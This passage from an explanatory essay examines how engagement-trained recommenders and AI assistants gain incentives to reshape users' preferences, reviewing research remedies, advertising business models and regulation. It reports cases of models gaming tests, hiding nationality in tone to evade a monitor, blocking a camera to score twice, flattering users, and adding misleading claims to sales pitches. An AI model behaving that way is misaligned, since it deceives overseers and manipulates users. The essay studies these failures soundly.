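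Shirali's result is purely mathematical. It assumes that users know what they value and that the algorithm knows how users of each type behave. Nobody has yet compared the thresholds with real behaviour. But the reasoning also applies beyond feeds. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming whatever they say, even if this delays their recovery. To get more useful replies, a user would have to turn down comforting ones, probably at a time when planning ahead is unusually hard.

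An agent could take over this effort. After a single instruction, it could refuse the singer throughout working hours, and it would not get impatient. But if its maker trained it on thumbs-up ratings, it might learn to let the singer through whenever the user was likely to reward it with a thumbs-up.

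## Removing the incentive to influence users

A company can also keep a target such as watch time but change how the system earns credit for it, so that changing the user no longer raises the score. Krueger and colleagues point out that managing incentives this way can discourage any strategy that relies on manipulating preferences, even if designers don't know what the strategy would look like. A filter, by contrast, has to detect each harmful output, and the one in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment missed many.

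The earlier video example shows how the main methods work. Content A yields 10 minutes of viewing in every session, while content B yields 8 at first, then 15 later because it changes the user's taste.

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all minutes over three sessions | 30 | 38 | B |
| Count only the present session | 10 | 8 | A |
| Score every session as if the user's taste had stayed the same | 30 | 24 | A |
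| Subtract 10 minutes for the change in taste | 30 | 28 | A |

A method that excludes B when B is a stream of complaints will also exclude B when B is a good drama, unless someone tells the system how to distinguish them.

### Short planning horizons

Some researchers recommend short horizons to protect against incentives to influence users, while others have found such incentives even within a single step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. A system can learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and slow influence has time to pay off. But long-term costs also count, such as the trust that a service loses through clickbait. A shorter horizon reduces the first two dangers but leaves those costs out.

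The paper also proves that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user in a simple setting, where the user can change once and never change back. This holds if the system can earn more per session, on average, after the change than it ever could without it. Content B meets this condition because it earns 15 minutes per session after the change, compared with 10 without it. Over just two sessions, B already earns more in total, 23 minutes compared with 20. If B rose to only 10.5 minutes, it would take six sessions to earn more. A five-session horizon would therefore protect the user from this weaker version of B but not from the original.

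### MONA: foresight from an overseer

A system that optimizes only for the present session would never suggest a language course that only becomes enjoyable in the third lesson. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to recover some of the foresight such a system lacks. The paper's senior author is Rohin Shah, the critic of Vendrov and Nixon's essay.

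MONA trains a system one step at a time, so the system gains nothing from rewards that it might collect later. An overseer, who can be a person or another model, estimates how useful each action will be in the future, and the system receives this estimate immediately:

MONA reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose an overseer thinks that introducing the user to a good drama is worth an extra 5 minutes, and that introducing them to a stream of complaints is worth nothing. The drama then scores 13, which is higher than content A, while the complaints score 8, which is lower. A short horizon alone cannot distinguish between the two. But this approach requires somebody to judge what each recommendation is likely to lead to, or to build a model that does.

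Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, none of which involved recommendations. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a small program and then the program itself. It earned one reward for writing valid tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests so easy that poor programs passed. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

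The second task was to assess loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

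Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher, who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, as healthy. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the teacher had very little money to spare. The monitor detected almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the label did not affect its decisions.

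In the third task, a program had to push one box into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. With a long horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box and score with both. With a horizon of one step and an accurate overseer, it pushed in a single box as intended. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, the program needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but in many cases it still worked without cheating over a range of horizons.

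### Approval that depends on results

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action before seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model finish each case and using the outcome in place of the overseer's approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that tone.

A video company could easily make the same mistake. If it trained the overseer on how long people watched in later sessions, the overseer would approve of content B for the same reason that a system with a long horizon would choose it. The proposal to ask users a week later whether they were glad to have seen a post has a similar weakness, since the post may have changed them. But immediate judgements are known to favour flattery. Other researchers have proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters the simulated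 consequences of an answer. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge actions in advance and deal with sycophancy by other means, because feedback based on consequences can restore the incentive to plan a deception over several steps.

MONA does not prevent harm that takes a single step. A flattering reply can earn an immediate thumbs up, and so can advice that encourages somebody to gamble. The system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. If the overseer is the user, this is still an incentive to influence the user.

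MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder until they saw how the game went, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited. They developed it for later systems whose strategies people may be unable to check.

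### Scoring a user who has not changed

A different method keeps the long horizon but removes the reward for changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from a causal influence diagram like the one for the video example. The system still earns reward for every effect of its actions on watch time, except those that pass through the user's taste.

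They call taste a "delicate" part of the system's environment, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be and easy to influence on purpose in harmful ways. Political beliefs are another example. To calculate the reward, the designers replace the user's actual taste with the taste the user would have had after some default action. If this is the user's taste before the first session, content B scores 8 minutes in each of the three sessions and loses with a total of 24 minutes against 30.

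In a small example from the paper, a robot earns points for reaching an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the robot arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push the person into a river. An ordinary learning system pushes the person and takes the short way. The path-specific system calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way.

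But if the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the robot adapts to events without causing them for its own benefit. In a recommender, this has the same weakness as a short horizon. If the service shows content B once while experimenting, and its designers then update their record of the user's taste, the service will show B in every later session.

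### Estimating the unchanged user

Nobody can observe what a user's taste would have been if they had never been shown content B. The path-specific paper suggests three ways to estimate it. Designers can simulate what would have happened under another recommender they trust, apply a rule for how tastes usually drift, or assume that taste stays as it was.

The choice can decide the result. Let p be the chance that the user would have acquired the taste for content B anyway, for example through friends. In the second and third sessions, B then scores 15 minutes with probability p and 8 otherwise, so its expected total is:

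8 + 2 × (8 + 7p) = 24 + 14p

This is more than A's 30 minutes if p is above about 0.43. Two teams with the same recommender and the same data could reach opposite decisions because one thinks the user would probably have found B without help. An experiment can't settle the matter either, because experiments can't identify path-specific effects without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. The paper's main suggestion is to calculate them in a simulation.

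Farquhar and colleagues tried all three estimates on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate and readers' loyalty as something a good service may fairly increase. All three slowed the drift of interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Loyalty changed as much as before. The experiment also explains why rotating recommenders among groups of users had failed on this site. Rotation slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which led them to show readers the same topics more often.

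None of the versions stopped the drift. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. A system can also change people harmfully without any incentive to do so. Suppose content C yields 11 minutes per session from a user with the original taste and slowly makes that user more hostile. It scores 33 minutes over three sessions and beats content A, although the system gains nothing from the hostility. The method therefore protects users only if influence that brings the system no advantage is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues think this is plausible for political views, which already withstand pressure from many sides, but they say it would be hard to prove.

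### Penalties for leaving a safe region

A penalty applies to a change in the user whether or not the system gains from it. A single penalty must exceed B's lead of 8 minutes to alter the choice between A and B over three sessions. The lead grows by 5 minutes with each session, so over ten sessions the penalty must exceed 43 minutes.

In a 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues developed a method that begins with a model of the user, trained on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences, uses them to predict the next choice, and learns from its errors. A company can then use the model to simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender it has not yet released.

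The researchers don't try to define a good preference. They list a few changes that they consider reasonably safe and penalise a recommender for departing from them. They start with no change at all, a standard that they call very crude. Since people's preferences also change on their own, they add the "natural" change that would occur if people saw a random selection of content. The recommender's score adds up three judgements of the items that the user chose:

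Score = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

If the user's natural preferences stay in their original state, content B scores 38 + 24 + 24 = 86 over three sessions, and content A scores 90. Equal weights are therefore enough for A to score higher over three sessions. Over eight sessions, B again scores higher, by 241 to 240, so a company that plans further ahead would have to give more weight to the two protective terms.

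Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle, and most people started near 130 degrees. People with preferences near 270 degrees chose very predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove nearly everyone towards 270 degrees, while preferences drifted towards 80 degrees under a random feed. The table gives average totals per person over a simulated run.

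| Measure | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as reported | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by showing people things to which their earlier selves would have given a slightly negative value. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%, a very large loss in an industry where a gain of 0.1% is considered a success. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is less impressive because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

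These results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated people change. When the learned user model replaced that knowledge, the penalised recommender still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The model's estimates ranked the two correctly, but they put the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value, which made it look much less harmful than it was.

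To infer users' preferences from their choices, Carroll and colleagues also assume that people mostly choose what they currently prefer. They acknowledge that this assumption may miss long-term preferences. The method could therefore end up protecting the tastes of the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model.

### Changes that people want

All these methods have trouble with teaching. If the designers of a maths tutor treated the student's knowledge as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for what the student learned, and would have no incentive to teach well. If they treated only the student's interests as delicate, the tutor could teach algebra but would gain nothing by making it enjoyable. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question, which their method leaves to the designers.

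Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both the path-specific method and the penalty on unnatural shifts leave out what the user thinks of the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Somebody with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would benefit him, even though a random selection of recipes might never have done so.

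People generally welcome changes in themselves that come from their own learning, but object when somebody else alters their tastes without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone labelled a fan of 1970s musicals could confirm this or have it treated as an anomaly.

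The proposal is attractive but untested. To ask for consent, the recommender has to predict how it will change the user's preferences, which requires the same kind of user model as the penalty does. Most people would probably ignore the questions, as they ignore rating buttons. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might learn to change meta-preferences and so obtain consent for everything else, but they argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what somebody wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. An assistant that talks to the same person every day might affect that wish more than a restaurant does.

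### Which self should decide

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether a better objective could solve the problem. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one. If it has influenced what she wants in the meantime, her satisfaction is poor evidence that it did the right thing.

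The paper represents a person as a set of possible selves, each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one self to another. It then compares eight objectives for the AI that differ in which selves' evaluations count.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Rewards changing people into selves that are easier to please |
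| The final self, looking back | Gives the AI free rein to persuade |
| The initial self | Can lock in early preferences |
| The selves the person would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve on that course |
| The self at each moment, but the AI may not alter the person's natural course | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| The present self, with a horizon of one step | Permits clickbait and gives up useful planning |
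| One self chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible self, which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning are close to the first row, because each click counts toward the reward when it happens. Training on raters' judgements is closer to the second row, because raters look at a finished answer that may have been written to win their approval.

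Relying on the user's initial self can also produce harmful influence, even though it seems safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial self pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even after he comes to hate the life.

The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. It is appealing because no possible self ends up worse off by its own standards than if the system had done nothing. The music service that could introduce pop listeners to jazz is an example, with pop given the figures of content A and jazz those of content B. The original listener values three sessions of jazz at 24 and three of pop at 30, so if inaction means playing the usual pop, the rule forbids the jazz, even though the later listener would be delighted with it.

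This verdict could change if the original listener had a meta-preference, such as a wish to become a jazz lover. If the listener values that more than the missing 6 minutes, both selves approve. The mathematics in the 2024 paper cannot yet express such a wish directly, and the paper suggests adding it. The paper also shows that changing the story behind an example can reverse people's judgement of it, even when the numbers stay the same. A formula that contains only the numbers therefore cannot distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence, and a person has to supply the distinction.

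Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no objective that is right in every case. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. They add that if no action open to a system would be acceptable to all of a person's possible selves, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.

### When A/B tests restore the incentive

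A company can still discard a protected recommender when it chooses between versions. Suppose a team trains a recommender with a path-specific objective, which leads it to show content A, and tests it for three sessions against an older version that shows content B. If the company compares the minutes that people actually watched, the older version wins by 38 to 30. An AI agent that tunes the recommender and keeps whatever raises live engagement would also discard the protection, particularly if the protection reduces engagement as much as the penalty did in the 2022 simulation.

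Farquhar and colleagues avoided this on the simulated news site by correcting the score that decided which recommenders to copy. The corrected score judged each recommender on readers whose interests it had not shifted. A company that wanted the same protection would have to judge its A/B tests by the minutes users would have watched if the recommender had not changed their interests. No live test can measure those minutes directly, so the company would have to rely on a model's estimate to turn down a version that people demonstrably watch for longer.

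## Revenue and law as sources of the incentive

A company needs a reason to reject a version of its product that demonstrably increases watch time. Some protections don't reduce engagement. Meta's survey model for Facebook's short videos, for example, raised both engagement and user ratings. Other protections do reduce it, such as the penalty on preference shifts that cut engagement by 30% in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. A company will probably adopt the first kind unprompted. Whether it adopts the second depends on how much revenue it loses when people use the product less, and on how much it would legally have to pay for refusing.

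### What an extra answer earns

Suppose a company can release one of two versions of an assistant. The brief version resolves a user's questions in 300 answers a month. The chatty version ends each answer with a teasing offer to say more, and takes 900 to resolve the same questions. Computing costs the company 0.2 cents per answer.

The company can make money in three ways. With advertising, one answer in ten carries an ad, users click on 1% of the ads, and each click earns $4. With a flat subscription, the user pays $8 a month. With pay-per-use, the user pays 1 cent per answer. The $8 is the American price of ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan. The $4 is the middle of the range OpenAI recommends to advertisers for their starting maximum bid, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The other figures are made up.

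| Revenue model | Monthly profit, brief version | Monthly profit, chatty version |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $1.20 − $0.60 = $0.60 | $3.60 − $1.80 = $1.80 |
| Flat subscription | $8.00 − $0.60 = $7.40 | $8.00 − $1.80 = $6.20 |
| Pay-per-use | $3.00 − $0.60 = $2.40 | $9.00 − $1.80 = $7.20 |

If a protective design cut use of the chatty version by 30%, the company would lose $0.54 per user per month with advertising and $2.16 with pay-per-use. With subscriptions, it would save $0.54.

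Pay-per-use pricing rewards long conversations most, but it also gives users the most reason to resist them, because every answer costs money. A business that pays for a million answers will notice if a competitor's assistant needs only a third as many. Users of an assistant funded by advertising don't have this financial reason to resist, since extra answers only take up their time.

The subscription looks safest, but the table covers only one month, and the company also needs people to renew. If the same share of users cancels each month, then on average:

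Total profit per user = monthly profit / monthly chance of cancelling

With a 10% chance of cancelling, the brief version earns $74 per user. The chatty version earns more if it lowers that chance below about 8.4%. At 8%, it earns $77.50. So a subscription company has a financial reason to encourage idle use only when it keeps enough people subscribed to cover its cost. An assistant might keep people subscribed by flattering them or making them feel attached to it. This qualifies the Netflix engineer's remark that a subscription business has no financial reason to maximise viewing.

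Advertising creates a second incentive that has little to do with how long people use an assistant. If users of the brief version clicked on 2% of ads instead of 1%, monthly profit would rise from $0.60 to $1.80, the same increase as from tripling the number of answers. An ad-funded assistant can therefore earn as much by steering a conversation towards a purchase as by prolonging it, and steering needs no extra computing.

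### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plan to show ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. Before the tests, it set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Two of them address the incentive directly, stating that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalisation, and always offer a way to avoid ads.

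OpenAI shows the ads only to adults on the free and Go plans, and keeps them away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. In the test, it chose ads by matching them with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October, a custom language model was interpreting what the user wanted over several turns and running the auction among advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

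ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that at the end of August, revenue was running at $1 billion a year and most campaigns either paid per click or used bidding optimised for outcomes. Steering users matters most under these kinds of payment. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers to date.

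OpenAI still has plenty of room to show more ads. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites data that only 43.4% of eligible American users and 27.8% of eligible Mexican users were seeing any. New Street Research, an analyst firm quoted in the same article, expects the share of chats that carry ads to rise from 20% in 2026 to 28% by 2030. OpenAI may also feel pressure to add them faster. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the $1 billion rate is below the $2.4 billion OpenAI first predicted for the year, and that about 60,000 advertisers were still active in early October. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that bookings for the full year were on course for $2.5 billion.

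### Pledges and practice

A pledge is evidence of what a company wants people to believe, and perhaps of what its managers intend. It also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. The table compares OpenAI's pledges with what is known about its conduct.

| OpenAI's pledge | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | OpenAI asserts this in its announcements but reports no test of it |
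| Ads are clearly labelled | The label has become less conspicuous |
| ChatGPT is not optimised for time spent | It suggests breaks in long sessions, but OpenAI also watches how often users return |
| Users can avoid ads | Plus and Pro have none; free users who opt out get fewer messages a day |
| Trust comes before revenue | OpenAI reports no effect on its own measures of trust, without publishing them |

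The clearest change is in how ChatGPT labels its ads. The first ads sat in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label at the top. According to AdExchanger, the latest ones have no box, and the label is off to one side. OpenAI maintains that the ads are still distinct from the answers. That may be true, but readers have to look harder to tell them apart than they did in February.

OpenAI can keep its pledge not to maximise time spent and still select for whatever brings people back. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions the same day. But OpenAI said it also tracks whether people return within a day, a week or a month, and it treats their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a reason to doubt this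 inference, and return visits reportedly helped the sycophantic GPT-4o update win its tests.

The promise that ads do not influence answers concerns the objective of the model that writes the answers. If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT has inherited a feed's revenue model without the feed's objective. Ad revenue could still affect answers through OpenAI's choice of which version to release. If OpenAI counted ad clicks in its A/B tests, a version whose answers made people more inclined to buy would tend to win, although nobody had trained it to sell anything. OpenAI has not said in its announcements which metrics it uses to choose between versions.

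In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of sponsored agents, a format in which the distinction between ad and answer matters less. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that speaks for the advertiser. OpenAI builds the agent from the advertiser's instructions and product list, and does not give the advertiser the transcripts. ChatGPT's own answers remain separate, but everything the sponsored agent writes is advertising. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o changed political opinions more in conversation than with a written message. If shopping works similarly, a sponsored agent will be much more persuasive than a link.

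Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that OpenAI's head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, called early results promising, particularly the depth of the conversations. Depth of conversation is an engagement measure, though here it applies to people who have chosen to talk to a shop. Shomair has ranked OpenAI's priorities as user trust, then user value, then advertiser value. He adds in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that partners sometimes ask for things that OpenAI refuses to do. He gave no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how much the ranking has cost the company.

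The incentive could become stronger in assistants that act without being asked. OpenAI's "dots" can suggest a family outing or buy something for the user. Advertisers would place a high value on appearing among these suggestions, because the user may never look at the alternatives. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI was focusing on the unpaid experience first. OpenAI does not currently use information from a user's dot to target ads. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson expects ads aimed at AI agents from 2027 and wants companies to be required to disclose the incentives behind them.

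### Anthropic's refusal and Meta's connection

Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with ads would also have to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for time spent and return visits, which agrees with the advertising row in the first table. It also expects the boundaries to blur once managers include advertising in their revenue targets. Eight months of ads in ChatGPT offer some support for this, mainly the fading ad label, though OpenAI's paid plans above Go are still free of ads.

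Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and concludes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That is too strong, since a company that depends on renewals gains from anything that prevents cancellations, helpful or not. Anthropic also leaves itself room to change the policy, writing that it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit it.

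Meta, by contrast, has connected its assistant to its feeds. It announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on its apps. In Meta's example, somebody who chats about hiking may see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta excluded conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics from ad targeting, and it did not initially introduce the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

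Here the data pass from the assistant to the recommender. Meta can profit from this without training the assistant for engagement. But the more people confide in the assistant, the better the recommender can predict their behavior, so Meta gains if the assistant encourages them to confide.

### Competing recommenders in a toy society

Users who dislike what an incentive does to a product can switch to another product. Carvalho (2021), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, tested this idea in a simulated society whose members keep changing both their friends and their recommender.

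The members are points in a network, and each is either a cooperator or a defector. Each member plays a prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. A member linked to a defector tries to replace that link, and the recommender suggests somebody new.

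Carvalho measures engagement by the number of replacements. Members linked only to cooperators are satisfied and ask for no more suggestions, so a recommender that suggests only cooperators removes the demand for its own service, like the perfect job site that Griffith described. It can keep members asking for more by suggesting defectors.

Members also imitate each other. If A compares itself with a neighbour B, it copies B's behaviour with this probability:

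p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's score − A's score)))

In the competition experiments, members can copy a neighbour's recommender by the same rule, with β set to 0.05. If neighbour B's total score is 20 points higher than member A's, A switches to B's recommender with a probability of 73%. If their scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

Carvalho ran the contests with 1,000 members and averaged the results over 30 runs. A newcomer started with 10% of the members. Members without a recommender looked for new links among their neighbours' neighbours.

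| Who uses what at the start | Cooperators at the end | Members using the newcomer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: no recommender | 0% | |
| Everyone: engagement recommender | 6% | |
| Everyone: aligned recommender | 52% | |
| 90% no recommender, 10% engagement recommender | 0% | 8% |
| 90% no recommender, 10% aligned recommender | 36% | 57% |
| 90% engagement recommender, 10% aligned recommender | 47% | 56% |

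The aligned recommender spread in both of its contests, and the engagement recommender did not. Where the engagement recommender had been dominant, competition raised the share of cooperators from 6% to 47%. Competition helped by displacing the engagement recommender's monopoly, but an aligned monopoly did slightly better, with 52% cooperators.

The contest between the recommenders was milder than their labels suggest. Carvalho could not train recommenders on so large a network and used fixed rules instead. The "engagement" recommender suggested random members, and the "aligned" one suggested random cooperators. Neither could adapt to its rival. Carvalho suspects that a recommender trained under competition would learn to treat people well until most of them had adopted it and then exploit them, but nobody has tested this in the model.

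Unlike real users, the members can also see how well their neighbours are doing overall and can switch without losing anything. A person choosing between two chatbots cannot see which one leaves its users better off after a year, and switching would mean leaving behind months of saved conversations.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou's experiments covered three markets, including the social media posts described earlier, and in each the audience could judge only by the messages. In the other two markets, the same two small models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon and campaign statements for real American candidates. Simulated customers and voters picked the messages to train on.

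The table shows one of El and Zou's two training methods, in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. An untrained model would win half its contests against itself.

| Market and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harmful content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
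| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |

The step can be small. In a pitch for a watch case, the original model did not mention the material, but the trained model praised its soft silicone, which appears nowhere in the product description. In the elections, the original model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", and the trained model described the same candidate as an opponent of the radical left's assault on it.

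El and Zou checked one of the results on people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The simulated customers therefore matched human preferences reasonably well, at least for electronics.

The headline numbers overstate the trade-off, though. El and Zou's abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The election figures combine one model's gain in votes with another model's rise in disinformation. Apart from populist rhetoric, the harms were initially rare, so a large percentage increase can be a small absolute change. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about three more misleading pitches in a thousand.

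Even so, the contrast with Carvalho's model is informative, because competition helped when people could compare results and did some harm when they could compare only messages. Users of real assistants fall in between. They can see whether a product shows ads, what it costs and how pleasant it is, and companies compete on these. Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials of February 2026. AdExchanger reported that by the middle of that month people were downloading Claude up to 225,000 times a day, compared with roughly 63,000 in January. Any Super Bowl commercial would have produced some of that rise, but it suggests that refusing ads can attract customers. Users cannot see when an assistant has left out a cheaper product or agreed with them too readily, so competition gives companies little reason to fix these faults and may even reward companies for them.

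### What the laws regulate

The law can address faults that customers overlook, and it already covers the silicone watch case. El and Zou point out that Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices in the United States, whether a person or an AI writes the pitch. Influence without false statements is harder to regulate, and legislators have tried several approaches.

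The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how large platforms manage risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks of their design, including risks to mental well-being. They must also offer a version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. The Act separately bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

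The Commission has used these powers against addictive design. In 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that let people earn points towards vouchers by watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok itself breaks the law through infinite scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. This is a formal accusation, which TikTok can answer before the Commission decides on a fine.

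That case challenges the design of the feed rather than any particular video, so it comes close to addressing the incentive. But the Act was written for platforms and search engines, and how much of it applies to an assistant depends on how regulators classify the assistant.

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems in general. Since February 2025, it has banned the marketing or use in the EU of systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide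 turnover, whichever is higher.

These conditions resemble the criteria in Carroll and colleagues' review of manipulation, especially covertness and harm. The company need not have intended the harm, so the law could cover a system that learned its techniques from ratings. But the harm must be significant, which excludes most of what engagement ranking is accused of. An assistant that encourages a vulnerable user to gamble might well break this law, while a feed that takes up half an hour of somebody's time every evening probably doesn't. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves.

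China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, restrict what providers may design them to do. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also required them to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required services offering emotional companionship not to obstruct users who wanted to leave. A regulator could test compliance with the last requirement from outside, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. A design goal is much harder to check, because a company can train a chatbot on return visits without writing down that it wants people to depend on it.

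California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users known to be minors must get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which encourage people to keep using a product, but legislators removed that part. The final law therefore does not stop operators from training for engagement.

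### Juries and the price of a design

American courts have addressed the matter through liability. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their services heavily since childhood. Her lawyers attacked features such as infinite scrolling and automatic playback rather than individual posts, because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. In the same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its services for children. That case concerned deception and child exploitation more than addictive design. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the one in Los Angeles.

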